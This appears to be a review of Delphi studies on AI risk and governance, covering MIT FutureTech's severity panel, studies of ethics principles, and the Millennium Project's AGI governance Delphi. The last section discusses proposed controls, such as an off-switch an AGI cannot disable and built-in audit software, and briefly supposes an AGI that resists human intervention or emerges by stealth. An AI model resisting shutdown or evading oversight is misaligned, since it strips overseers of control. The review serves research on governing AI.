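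A bigger ambiguity is whether the question refers to a single disaster or the sum of many small losses. MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group behind the study, gives the question as how likely each level of harm is "to occur from" a risk over five years. Spread over that period, $100 billion is $20 billion a year. In several anonymous comments, one or more people treat $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level and say that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks have already passed it. On this reading, the catastrophe is already happening and the right answer is close to 100%. A panellist who pictures a sudden disaster might instead answer 3%, and the average of the two answers would reflect neither view.

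The form also gave no instruction on whether to subtract benefits. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's pay, the loss would count as catastrophic on this scale, even if the net benefit to society was large.

The answer format may have raised the figures further. A panellist who had no idea and spread the 100 points evenly would give each risk a 20% chance of catastrophe, which is close to the highest figure in the study. The published percentages are also means, so a few high answers could place a risk among the 18 even if most of its raters put the chance of catastrophe far below 10%. Saeri and colleagues give no medians for this chance, but they report that panellists disagreed most about this part of the scale.

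The related claim that all 24 risks stay above 5% even with mitigations is weaker still, because one of the 24 is harm to AI systems that might be sentient. None of the ten kinds of harm on the scale could apply to an AI system, so the team instructed panellists to adapt the one about human rights. Many found this confusing, so the team left the risk out of its main charts. One panellist was more than 99.999% sure that the risk did not exist.

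The headline still accurately reports the panel's answers, and it is useful evidence that people who study these risks expect very large losses from many of them. But the panelists gave one set of points for all ten kinds of harm together, so no later analysis can separate the chance of a million deaths from the chance of a $100 billion loss. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions have produced far lower figures.

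This also affects the paper's main policy argument. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and the two they cite are guidelines for American dams. A dam failure is a definite event that engineers can describe in advance, and its main harm is deaths downstream. A limit designed for dam failures doesn't carry over to a 10% estimate that may mostly reflect accumulated fraud.

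### Eighteen risks at once

In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues rule out combining the estimates for the 18 risks into an overall chance of catastrophe. They did not ask for the joint probability, and catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18).

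The categories also overlap heavily. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, that would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Panellists could also blame it on a race between developers or on weak regulation, so a single event could appear under four or five headings. Some panellists did attribute harms to causes like these. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%, because such failure leads to racing and unsafe deployment, and gave autonomous weapons as an example. Another described the risks from many AI agents interacting as more a catalyst for other risks than a separate risk.

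If the overlap were complete, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The published numbers are compatible with any probability from 21.5% to near certainty. One more question on the form would have narrowed this range considerably.

### People who rate their own fields

People who have worked on AI-enabled weapons for years know more about them than most people, but may also have chosen the field because it seemed dangerous. Every severity estimate in the study comes from people with this kind of attachment to the subject. The comparison between risks would still be valid if worry were equally strong in all fields, but there is no reason to expect that. The 12% figure for environmental harm under pragmatic mitigations comes from the 34 people who claimed to know about it, the smallest group of all.

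A separate question offers a partial check. Panellists from every field picked up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most over the next five years. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of panellists, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have averaged 12.5%, so even the top risk got only about twice the share expected by chance. Saeri and colleagues describe the result as dispersion, not consensus.

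Competitive dynamics and false information are both in the top five for severity but are missing from this list. The widest gap they mention is for overreliance on AI, which ranked 8th for concern and 20th for severity. They suggest that risks outside one's own field may be more salient, or that panellists care about things the severity scale doesn't capture. The comments support the second explanation. One panellist chose overreliance because human judgment would erode slowly and might never recover, and such a loss is hard to express in deaths or dollars within five years.

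Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities rank in the top five on both questions. This is probably the study's most robust result, because it doesn't depend on where the threshold for catastrophe is set or on what expertise participants claimed.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on their vulnerability to each risk and their responsibility for addressing it. AI users and people who don't use AI but are affected by its decisions had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Affected non-users mostly got 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI and governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) had the highest responsibility ratings, 4 or 5 for most risks. Companies that supply computing power and data were rated among the least vulnerable, with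 a median of 2 for most risks. Of 14 economic sectors, the panel judged information, finance and national security the most exposed.

Saeri and colleagues point out that passengers and aircraft makers have a similar relationship. But aviation has compulsory standards and liability rules that give manufacturers a reason to protect passengers, and they argue that the equivalents for AI are new or missing.

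Some panellists rejected the majority view of responsibility, and their reasons show that the ratings depend on what "responsibility" means. One insisted that governance actors bear minimal responsibility for AI fraud because their job is to hold others accountable, just as judges are not responsible for crime. Another thought users should carry more of the blame for discriminatory outputs than developers, since nobody holds a knife maker responsible for stabbings. The study's definition combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm. An actor can score high on one of these and low on another, which a single rating from 1 to 5 can't express. Saeri and colleagues consider these disagreements largely normative, so further rounds would not settle them.

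Unlike the severity ratings, these had a consensus threshold, but the paper gives three versions of it. The captions of the supplementary charts require at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median. The methods section also requires more than 60% to fall exactly on the median, while a supplement on design decisions puts that second requirement at more than 50%. An item with 55% of answers on the median and 95% within one point would pass under the first and third versions but fail under the second.

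The choice of consensus rule may partly explain why Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about the extremes. Panellists reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5) but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). On a scale that stops at 5, a median of 5 means that more than half of the panel answered 5, so those items automatically meet the 50% condition, whereas an item can have a median of 3 without most of the panel answering 3.

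### How far the answers moved

Holding three rounds gives panellists the chance to change their minds, but the paper doesn't compare results from one round to the next. Its supplements reproduce only a few examples of the group results that panellists saw between rounds. MIT FutureTech's published severity chart uses only third-round data, and the charts described in MIT's *Delphi findings* compare the two scenarios but not the rounds. The team says all its data is public, so others could make the comparison.

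The supplements include a selection of written comments, three to five for each risk. In nine of them, the panellist describes changing a rating, and none of the nine clearly describes lowering one. One panellist raised their rating of schools and universities from minimally to highly vulnerable to failures among interacting AI agents after reading others' comments about tutoring bots and grading systems. Another moved away from the group, raising several ratings for overreliance because the other experts seemed to underestimate it. At least seven panellists wrote that they were keeping their answer after reading the feedback or reconsidering. One of them maintained that every kind of actor is highly vulnerable to false information, regardless of the consensus.

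The team chose the comments for clarity and range of reasons, so the proportions among them can't be generalized. Still, only one of the nine changes concerns severity, the question that produced the headline figures. The other eight concern vulnerability or responsibility.

The form also filled in each panellist's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but made keeping them the default. The supplement's sample of feedback on vulnerability comes from the second and third rounds, but its sample on severity comes from the third alone, so panellists may have had only one chance to reconsider severity after seeing other people's views. As published, the study can't show whether its severity figures differ from those the same experts would have given in a single questionnaire.

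### Reception and use

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers follow AI risk closely. The response was muted on LessWrong, a related forum, where the post's copy is listed with 14 points and no comments. Panellists had already made much of the obvious criticism. The gap in the scale and the confusion over AI welfare appear in both their comments and the paper's list of limitations. Many of the paper's 188 authors were also panellists, which leaves fewer specialists to criticise it from outside.

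The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is less cautious than the paper. It attributes three implications to the experts: stronger controls, enforceable rules for developers, and international coordination with structural reform. But the 272 experts rated harms, exposure and responsibility. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that they didn't ask the panel which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt. The three implications are the team's own conclusions and may well be right, but the study doesn't show that the experts support them.

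Businesses have been the main audience so far. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis. MIT's Sloan business school recommended the results to managers as a way to sort through a confusing set of risks. *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About* (2026), from the software vendor Airia, praises the study for offering probabilities where most frameworks offer only categories, and tells companies that the findings have direct implications for how they run AI governance. A company could reasonably use the ranking as a checklist, but putting the percentages into a budget would be a mistake, because they describe worldwide harm on a scale with a missing band, not losses at any one firm. None of these uses is a government decision, although the panel included national policymakers and staff of the British and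 Korean AI safety institutes.

The full headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) states that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The study's figure was an average probability of about 20%, not a share of scientists. Sophos had misread Müller and Bostrom's 18% in the same way eleven years earlier. The article's summary does call the figure a 20% chance, but it describes the outcome as something that harms humanity or kills a million people, and leaves out the $100 billion.

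## Delphi studies of AI ethics principles and governance priorities

In many academic Delphi studies of AI, panelists consider what people should do about it and produce a list of principles, policies or research questions instead of probabilities. Events can't prove such a list wrong. A better test is how much its items would require the panelists to give up, because a principle that requires nobody to give up anything gives a government little to act on.

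Six studies show the range of questions put to Delphi panels. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020) asked specialists which questions about AI forecasting deserve priority. Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (*Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, 2023) looked for the most pressing ethical problems and the best remedies. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025) questioned European experts about the EU's AI rules. Crompton, Burke and colleagues (*Governing generative AI in higher education*, 2026) drew up a framework for university policies. Sonnenberg, Wiljer and colleagues (*Principles for Responsible AI in Health Professions Education, Research, and Care*, 2026) wrote principles for people who work, teach or study in health care. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*,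 2026) asked how existing research ethics apply to trials of AI that screens patients without a specialist.

| Study | Panel | Answers in each round | Rule for agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Economists and forecasting specialists; 32 invited | 15, 12 | Average scores | Nearly 40 questions and about 30 methods scored, all published |
| Stahl and colleagues | Mostly European experts on AI ethics and human rights; 231 invited | 41, 26, 43 | Average scores, then a count of votes | 52 remedies cut to 15; no consensus |
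| Ojanen and colleagues | EU officials, academics, NGOs and a few people from industry; 203 invited | 22, 19 | 60%, 70% or 80% on two neighbouring answers | Agreement graded for each item |
| Crompton and colleagues | Academics and education leaders from 22 countries; 41 invited | 35 joined for all three phases | Panel's review of themes | Eight policy areas, all kept |
| Sonnenberg and colleagues | Educators, clinicians, AI specialists and patients | 120, 75 | 70% | 58 of 61 statements passed, none rejected; ten principles |
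| Nichol and colleagues | Experts in medicine, AI, ethics and policy, and patient advocates; 24 invited | 12, 10, 13 | 80% for strong agreement, 60% for moderate | 9 statements strongly agreed, 2 moderately, 4 divisive |

None of the six studies used the core procedure of a classic Delphi, in which panellists score an item, see the group's scores and then score the same item again on the same scale. Two had only one scored round. Stahl's panel rated 52 remedies and then voted on a shortlist. Ojanen's team wrote new questions for the second round and let new people join. None of the six can therefore show whether feedback changed anyone's mind. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), which covers a narrower technical subject, followed the classic design. Its panel rescored statements over three rounds, and nobody dropped out.

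### One principle from first draft to final vote

The wording of the first of Sonnenberg's ten principles changed as the panel worked on it. The team began with guidelines on how health professionals should behave on social media and tried them out on 24 people at two professional meetings. The draft that followed opened with "Curation of information is a personal responsibility" and included instructions to handle data with care, understand that AI can amplify bias, and use AI in ways that promote fairness.

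Three focus groups with a total of 37 members then helped turn this into a "professional duty". The new version, still addressed to "you", made each professional responsible for keeping their knowledge of AI current, following their organisation's policies, pressing for suitable tools and helping to improve those tools' performance.

In the first Delphi round, 120 people completed a survey rating each statement's importance from 1 to 5. A statement passed if at least 70% of respondents gave it 4 or 5 and fewer than 15% gave it 1 or 2. Respondents commented that responsibility extends beyond individual behaviour to institutions. The third version therefore described responsible use as "both an individual and collective duty" to which individuals, teams and institutions all contribute.

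In the second round, 75 people voted to include or exclude each revised principle, or marked themselves undecided. All ten principles reached the 70% needed for inclusion, but the paper gives no separate figure for the first principle. The team then edited the text again without another vote, extending the first principle from health settings to education and research and removing the advice to apply best practices and to help refine policies as new concerns emerge. The team's rule was to adjust wording only where this left the intent unchanged, but these cuts removed two recommendations to individuals.

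Each revision made the principle easier to accept but less clear about who has to do what. If an AI tool misreads a scan, the final text leaves unclear whether the doctor, the department or the hospital is accountable. Sonnenberg and colleagues themselves warn that apparent agreement may reflect "convergence on least-objectionable wording".

The question put to the panel also made rejection unlikely. Another of the ten principles is to work within the law, which few professionals would rate unimportant. Overall endorsement of the framework rose from 89% in the first round to 96% in the second, but the team invited only people who had expressed interest in continuing for the second round, so some of the rise may be due to sceptics leaving.

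### Where agreement stops

Stahl's panel went into more practical detail, where its members no longer agreed. In the first round, panellists named problems and remedies in their own words. In the second, they rated 52 remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. In the third, each could pick up to three of the 15 remedies with the highest average scores.

Sixteen of 43 people chose a set of methods for testing AI systems systematically and comprehensively, making it the most popular remedy. An even spread of the 117 votes would have given each remedy about eight. Even the people who chose testing disagreed on who should do it, with suggestions including "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition". As measures of success, they proposed the number of applications, reports and standardisation. Stahl and colleagues had expected at least some areas of general agreement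 but concluded that they had found none.

Ojanen's panel also agreed on an aim but not on the means. In the first round, 86% thought strong global AI governance, through treaties or international bodies, was desirable by the end of the decade. In the second, the team asked which forums mattered for global cooperation. Only 58% rated international agreements as important, below the lowest consensus level, and the United Nations scored considerably lower. The two groups of respondents overlapped only partly, so the change in membership may explain some of the difference. A proposal to regulate the chips and computing power behind AI also reached only 58%.

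But the same panel agreed on some quite concrete points. Eighty per cent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, and 84% considered it important to give the authorities enough resources to enforce the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. A better explanation than abstraction for these results is that the panellists had little to lose by agreeing. Only one person from industry answered the second round, so almost no respondents stood to lose from the end of self-regulation, and nobody had to say which budget should pay for enforcement.

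Questions that force a choice reveal trade-offs. Most of Ojanen's panel found new forms of citizen participation, such as citizen panels, highly desirable. But when panellists were asked to rank governance priorities, participation came last, and transparency, fairness and trustworthiness came first. Panellists complained that ranking was difficult because many options seemed equally important, so the team dropped ranking questions from the second round. This made the form easier to answer but removed the questions that best revealed trade-offs.

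The format also partly explains why Sonnenberg's panel was nearly unanimous while Stahl's did not reach consensus. Sonnenberg's panellists could support all ten principles, while Stahl's could support only three of 15 remedies. If Sonnenberg's panel had had to choose three of the ten principles, it might have looked just as divided.

### Desirable but unlikely

Panellists often doubt that what they want will happen. In Ojanen's panel, 86% wanted strong global governance by 2030, but only 28% thought it likely. Gruetzemacher's panel rated research questions and found a similar gap between importance and feasibility. The question of how effectively AI can be forecast over the long term received 4.1 out of 5 for importance but 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of any question.

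Stahl and colleagues produced their shortlist by averaging scores for desirability, feasibility and probability. Such a list can mislead readers about which measures the panel most wants. For example, a hypothetical new law that scores 4.7 for desirability, 3.2 for feasibility and 2.6 for probability would average 3.5, while an expert committee that scores 3.6, 4.2 and 4.2 would average 4.0. The committee would rank higher even though the panel considers the law more desirable. In the study, panellists did rate existing measures such as expert groups and codes of conduct as more probable than desirable, and both reached the shortlist.

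No legislation made the list for the final vote, so nobody could choose a law at that stage. Stahl and colleagues found this one of their most surprising results and took it to mean that experts did not see legislation as a priority, but the averaging may partly explain it.

### How much agreement is enough

Researchers have no common definition of consensus. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi* cites a systematic review in which most Delphi studies had no formal criterion for consensus, though most still reported whether they had reached it. An item with 75% support would pass in Sonnenberg's study, count as moderate agreement in Nichol's and reach the middle of Ojanen's three levels. The strict rule that Saeri and colleagues used for their 272 experts measures distance from the median, so it can't be compared directly with any of these.

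Ojanen's consensus levels are also easier to reach than they look, because the team added up whichever two neighbouring answers had the largest combined share. Even if panellists were spread evenly over a five-point scale, any neighbouring pair would hold 40%. A prediction that governments would severely restrict larger AI models within a few years drew 41% "unlikely" and 41% neutral answers. The study labels this a high consensus at 82%, even though two-fifths of the panel took no side.

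Some organisers leave part of the decision about consensus until after the vote. *Development of the ChatGPT, Generative Artificial Intelligence and Natural Large Language Models* (2023), a plan for guidelines on using such models in academic work, set the threshold at 80% but let the core team decide whether borderline items went forward. Stahl and colleagues declared a lack of consensus without stating a threshold. Their conclusion is sound, since the top remedy won votes from only 37% of the panel, but a less clear result would have been open to dispute.

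Some of the scores are based on very few answers. Ten people rated Nichol's statements. In Gruetzemacher's study, the question rated most important was how best to validate forecasts of AI progress, but its score of 4.62 came from eight people, and only two people scored some of the methods.

### Publishing the disagreement

Defenders of these studies reply that a Delphi doesn't need to end in agreement. The policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff described in 1970, is a variant meant to map the options and the arguments for and against them. Ojanen and colleagues argue that this suits AI, where policy questions have no single correct answer and the technology changes quickly. On this view, finding where agreement ends is the most useful part of a study, and it is lost when the final list hides disagreement.

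Nichol's study supports this defence. The panel considered an AI tool that screens children with diabetes for retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The paper lists the four statements that split the panel beside those that won agreement, so readers can see quite precisely where the panel disagreed. At least 80% agreed that a key problem in evaluating medical AI is knowing whether it will work at other sites and in other populations, but the panel divided over whether this problem makes AI different from other medical interventions. A regulator can learn from this that experts agree the risk exists but disagree about whether AI trials need their own ethical rules.

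The panel then met online, where members could see who held which opinion. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes judging AI companies' safety policies through a Delphi study with a workshop, warns that participants may move towards the views of "leading" experts instead of the strongest arguments. Nichol's panel did not resolve its central disagreement at the meeting. Panellists agreed that AI trials differ somewhat from other trials, but not on how much they differ or whether the difference justifies changing the ethical framework. The study's nine recommendations leave that question open and cover matters such as disclosing training data, testing for bias and planning for patients' access to treatment.

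Ojanen and colleagues publish the spread of answers to their rating questions, so readers can judge the level of agreement for themselves rather than rely on the consensus labels. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report the standard deviation and number of raters for each score.

The defence works less well for Sonnenberg's study. The paper doesn't identify the three statements that missed the threshold, and Sonnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they give no detailed account of divergent views. They do report one dispute, over whether a principle on building fairness into AI systems was needed as well as one on reducing bias in use. The panel kept both, but readers can't tell how many people objected. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) describes a related weakness of consensus methods, the loss of "conditional nuance". An expert may support a rule only under certain conditions, and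 a vote to include it doesn't record those conditions.

### Who takes part and who stays

Most of the panels come from rich countries in Europe and North America. In Sonnenberg's final round, 92% of respondents were from Canada or the United States. Stahl and colleagues say their mostly European invitation list gives their findings a "European flavour". Ojanen's study is about EU law, so its focus on Europe is reasonable, but its results don't show what governments elsewhere would accept.

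Crompton's panel is the main exception, with members on six continents, including three from multilateral organisations that serve low-income countries. It still settled on familiar headings, including academic integrity, privacy, equitable access and human oversight. This may mean that universities everywhere face the same problems, or that broad headings hide the differences, because "equitable access" requires something different where students lack a reliable internet connection. The panellists also helped write the paper, which gave them a chance to correct misreadings but made it harder to separate the panel's views from the organisers'.

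Dropout between rounds can also change the result. Ten of Ojanen's 22 first-round respondents did not return. The *Canada Protocol* (2019), an ethics checklist for AI in mental health and suicide prevention, lost half of its 16 panellists between its two rounds. Stahl's final round instead drew more people than the one before, and at least 17 of the 43 who voted on the shortlist had not supplied usable ratings when the panel drew it up. Ethics approval required fully anonymous data, so the team couldn't track individuals between rounds.

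### From list to policy

It is hard to show that regulators, standards bodies or funders have adopted any of these lists. Sonnenberg and colleagues have produced a guide and toolkit for applying their principles, but leave formal endorsement by professional bodies to future work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues offered their agenda to researchers, but it did not oblige any funder to support the work. Delphi checklists for reporting medical AI research are easier to put into use, since journals can require authors to follow them.

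Principles from a Delphi study can compete with official guidelines, as they do for generative AI in research. In *Core principles of responsible generative AI usage in research*, 16 experts agreed over three rounds on eight principles, including data security, accountability and transparency. They also produced a checklist. A SIPS conference talk, *Core Principles for Responsible Generative AI Use in Research* (2026), later presented the framework. The EU's official guidelines drew instead on existing documents, such as the European code of conduct for research integrity, according to BayFOR's *Guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*. The Irish university SETU then based its own rules on the EU's, according to its *Core Principles*, and institutions that need rules quickly have good reason to copy a public authority they already answer to.

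Involving officials earlier might help. The privacy study's organisers invited regulators to comment on the draft report before the panel voted, so they could raise practical objections, though this did not commit them to using the result.

EU research programmes funded both Stahl's and Ojanen's studies, but EU policy has not followed either panel closely. Stahl's panel produced a shortlist that included no legislation, and the EU later passed the AI Act. Ojanen's panel put enforcement first, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital laws. Ojanen and colleagues fear it could remove some of the tools needed to enforce the Act.

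## The Real-Time Delphi on governing AGI

Most of those panels considered AI already in use, but the Millennium Project, the futures research organisation that ran one of the first Real-Time Delphis, asked how the world should govern AGI before anyone had built it. In the first phase of its study, in 2023, it collected the views of 55 prominent people on 22 questions. In the second, a Real-Time Delphi from 15 November to 31 December 2023, it put 41 possible requirements and five models of global governance to a larger panel. In the third, it released five scenarios running to 2035 in August 2026. Most Delphi panellists gave the highest rating to rules about how an AGI should behave, such as never posing as a person, but far fewer gave it to the licences, inspections and audits that would enforce those rules.

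### From 22 questions to 41 requirements

Many of the Delphi's ideas come from one paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*. Jerome Glenn, chief executive of The Millennium Project, wrote it for the European Commission in February 2023, according to the project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023). He argued that the conditions built into the first AGI would decide whether a later superintelligence benefited humanity. The paper contains 18 such conditions, seven models of governance and a set of open questions, many of which went to the 55 leaders almost unchanged.

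The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) presents the answers of 55 leaders, including company heads, academics, UN officials and a science-fiction author. Some gave interviews, some wrote their answers, and the project took the views of others from public statements, such as those of OpenAI's Sam Altman on YouTube and his company's blog. In November 2023 The Millennium Project (2023) told its planning committee that it had interviewed about 25 people and "documented another 30", but its later press release described interviews with all 55 (The Millennium Project, 2026). ChatGPT, which was not on the list of 55, also answered two of the questions.

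Some of this material reappears, often word for word, among the items in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), the report on the Delphi:

| Earlier idea | Delphi item | Panellists rating it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Glenn: an AGI cannot turn off its own off-switch | An AGI cannot turn off the human-controlled off-switch, or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
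| ChatGPT: an audit system pauses the AGI after an unexpected action and finds out why it failed | Built-in audit software does the same | 55% |
| Glenn: the AGI logs changes to its neural network, like a flight recorder | Users keep a log of AGI use, like a flight recorder | 33% |
| Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer: give AGI a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | The same words | 29% |
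| Irakli Beridze, a UN official: study how the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties verify compliance, though all have major drawbacks for AI | A UN agency should learn from how those treaties verify compliance | 28% |

Some proposals changed in substance when they were reworded for the Delphi. Glenn's flight recorder put the burden on the machine, but the Delphi's version put it on users, and one panellist objected that this would open the door to privacy violations. The Delphi also left out Beridze's warning about the treaties. ChatGPT's answer repeats a passage from Glenn's paper about a "pause command", including the worry that software patches could build up and create anomalies of their own. Someone had presumably given the chatbot his text. If so, Glenn's own idea was treated as an outside contribution and sent to the panel for rating.

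The 41 items left out some of the leaders' sharpest disagreements. Goertzel thought that controlling AGI worldwide would take "global 1984-style fascist enforcement". An anonymous expert retired from the OECD wanted invasion of a country to be possible as a last resort, and thought a pause of 10 to 20 years might become necessary. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who funds AI safety work, favoured limiting the computation used to train a model, because inspectors can measure it. No item offered a moratorium or a cap on training computation, although these were among the most concrete proposals the project had collected.

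### Strong support for the off-switch

Panellists scored six lists of items for inclusion in a system for governing nonmilitary AGI. The project ranked the items in each list by the share of panellists who gave them a 9 or 10, and it presents the first list most prominently. The top item in that list, with 70%, was the ability of humans and automatic systems to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules. Compliance with a possible UN convention got 57%, and continuous audit by software embedded in the AGI came last with 29%.

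Across all six lists, rules for the AGI itself scored highest. A protected off-switch got top marks from 75% of respondents, a requirement that an AGI identify itself as AI from 74%, and a ban on operation or changes by unauthorised people or machines from 73%. Measures that give an outside body power over developers scored lower. Unannounced inspections got 47%, UN access to an AGI's code 40%, and the power to intercept the chips and electricity of repeat offenders 38%. National licensing got only 39%, although four of the six lists ask how a UN agency should certify national licences. Ojanen's European panel had likewise agreed on strong global governance but not on the forum for it.

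A low share doesn't necessarily mean opposition, because an 8 counts the same as a 1. The project published no averages or spreads for the 41 items, so readers can't tell lukewarm support from rejection. It also didn't publish the number of raters per item. It counted 2,109 answers, including 920 on the five governance models. If every rating counted as one answer, the remaining 1,189 would mean an average of at most 29 raters per item, but if one person's ratings of a whole list counted as one answer, each item could have had nearly 200.

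The comments also show that panellists used the scale in different ways. One gave two items an 8 because of doubts that the UN could implement them, and marked a third down to 7 as unrealistic. Another gave a 10 to watching for early signs of superintelligence, mostly to make discussion of the subject more likely. These scores therefore mix importance with feasibility and the wish to promote a topic. Stahl's team had tried to separate desirability from feasibility by asking about them in different questions.

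The study had no consensus threshold either. Its summary of recommendations includes the three lowest-scoring items. The lowest, on learning from weapons treaties, comes first in the list of recommendations for the UN.

### Five models for the whole world

Panellists also rated how effective each of five global arrangements would be. In the table, the shares come from the published counts:

| Model | Raters | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low |
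|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and NGOs, assisted by narrow AI systems that carry out specific governance tasks | 179 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to existing UN and trade bodies | 184 | 46% | 29% | 24% |
| Decentralised emergence of an AGI that nobody owns | 187 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few computing centres under international supervision | 180 | 42% | 23% | 36% |
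| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 190 | 41% | 33% | 26% |

The project reports 51% for the first model and 47% for the second because it added rounded percentages. For the first, the count was 90 of 179 people, a majority of one. The panel was most divided over the computing centres, an idea the project credits to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The ratings don't show which model the panel preferred, because panellists didn't have to choose between them. The "high" and "very high" shares add up to about 225%, so panellists who rated all five models considered about two of them effective on average. Some of those combinations make little sense. For example, an agency that licenses AGI needs an owner to hold the licence, but the decentralised model has no owner, which one panellist said "means no accountability".

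The choice of models raises further doubts. The question about decentralised AGI gave SingularityNET, a platform for AI developers, as an example. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, and an editor from its magazine was on the project's nine-person AGI team. The question also compared an ownerless AGI with the internet, which "no one owns", a claim one panellist disputed.

The panel could not separately rate the best-known proposal, an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Glenn put it first in his own list of models, but commented that it would probably be too static for AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the 55 leaders, had said that something like the IAEA "would be a start". When asked for their own models in the last question, several panellists returned to nuclear controls, and others suggested copying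 aviation safety, drug approval or the World Health Organization.

### Objections in the comments

Much of the panellists' disagreement appears in their comments but not in their ratings, and a good deal of it concerns the UN. Some thought the UN was the only feasible home for global governance. Others thought few people would take it seriously, or wanted an agency that could make declarations but not enforce them. Sceptics pointed to land mines, drugs and biological weapons, which international bodies have failed to control even though inspectors can at least find them physically.

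Some panellists also doubted that civilian rules would reach the developers who matter. One expected AGI to emerge first from military research, which the six lists left out. Compulsory registration might drive developers underground, so one suggestion was to give those who volunteer for monitoring early access to the most advanced chips. Another panellist dismissed the supervised computing centres, arguing that anyone with a high-end gaming computer can develop AI. That objection was weak even in 2023, because training a leading model already took thousands of specialised chips.

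The technical objections were more serious. Half the panel gave top marks to proof that an AGI is aligned with agreed values, but a panellist pointed out that nobody can prove this even of another human. Auditing the training material for bias would mean checking trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. The popular off-switch could do great damage if it cut power to an AGI that runs essential services, and an attacker or a careless operator might trigger it, so one panellist proposed shutting down separate modules instead. Sixty per cent of the panel gave a 9 or 10 to the three laws of robotics devised by the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, but another panellist noted that Asimov himself repeatedly showed them to be inadequate.

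A few panellists rejected the premise of the study. One trusted private competition more than public regulation and asked who regulates the regulators. Another saw a 90% chance that within six years a "singularity" would leave humans unable to influence AI at all. A third thought no global model could work until AGI was a mature technology with well-understood failures. Glenn argues for starting early because a treaty and an agency could take ten or twenty years to set up, by which time AGI may already exist. Both could be right, in which case waiting until AGI is understood well enough to write suitable rules would mean waiting until it is too late to shape it.

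### The panel and the case for a wide one

The project counted 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, of whom 229 answered at least one question. It reported that 113 answered none, although 338 minus 229 is 109. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes a survey of 335 people, which is close to the number who signed in but about 46% more than the number who answered any questions.

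The regional breakdown was 39% from Europe, 22% from North America, 19% from Latin America, 17% from Asia and 3% from Africa, a wider spread than in Saeri's panel. But the exact percentages fit a base of 306 people, so they probably include many who looked but did not answer. Of those who gave their gender, 76% were men.

The project recruited through its nodes, the local groups that represent it around the world, and through other contacts. As a result, the published list of participants includes five people from one Basque consultancy and many professional futurists. Four of the nine members of the project's AGI team also took part, including Glenn and Theodore Gordon, co-author of RAND's 1964 forecasting study. Four votes hardly change a percentage based on 180 people, but recruiting from a network that shares the organisers' outlook could change it considerably. People who think global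 governance of AGI is pointless also had little reason to fill in the form.

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* argues that governance will fail if only "a small circle of experts and powerful states" designs it. The Delphi report adds that trusted rules will need politicians, lawyers, diplomats and ethicists as well as AGI specialists. It also suggests that even people who signed in without answering may have learned something from the proposals.

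The argument works well for questions of value, such as how much power an international agency should have over national governments. A diplomat's opinion on that is worth at least as much as a programmer's. The argument is weaker for the question of whether embedded software can audit a system that rewrites its own code, because extra votes from non-specialists add no knowledge there. The organisers recognised this difference in their invitation, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), where they described the first two sets of questions as more suited to people with AI experience and told everyone to answer only what they felt comfortable with. But the published results don't separate the groups, so readers can't check whether AI specialists were less confident in the off-switch than lawyers.

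### Missing revisions

Some participants clearly read other people's comments before writing their own. When one panellist warned that a superintelligence might emerge by stealth, another replied that this was why the world needed to monitor early indicators. Someone else, writing about audits, agreed with "others" that impartial regulators would be hard to find.

The project doesn't report how many participants returned or how many changed a rating. Without those figures, readers can't distinguish the results from those of a one-shot survey with a comment box. Comparing early and late answers would have given some indication of whether the comments affected the answers, and the online form could presumably have recorded the time of each answer.

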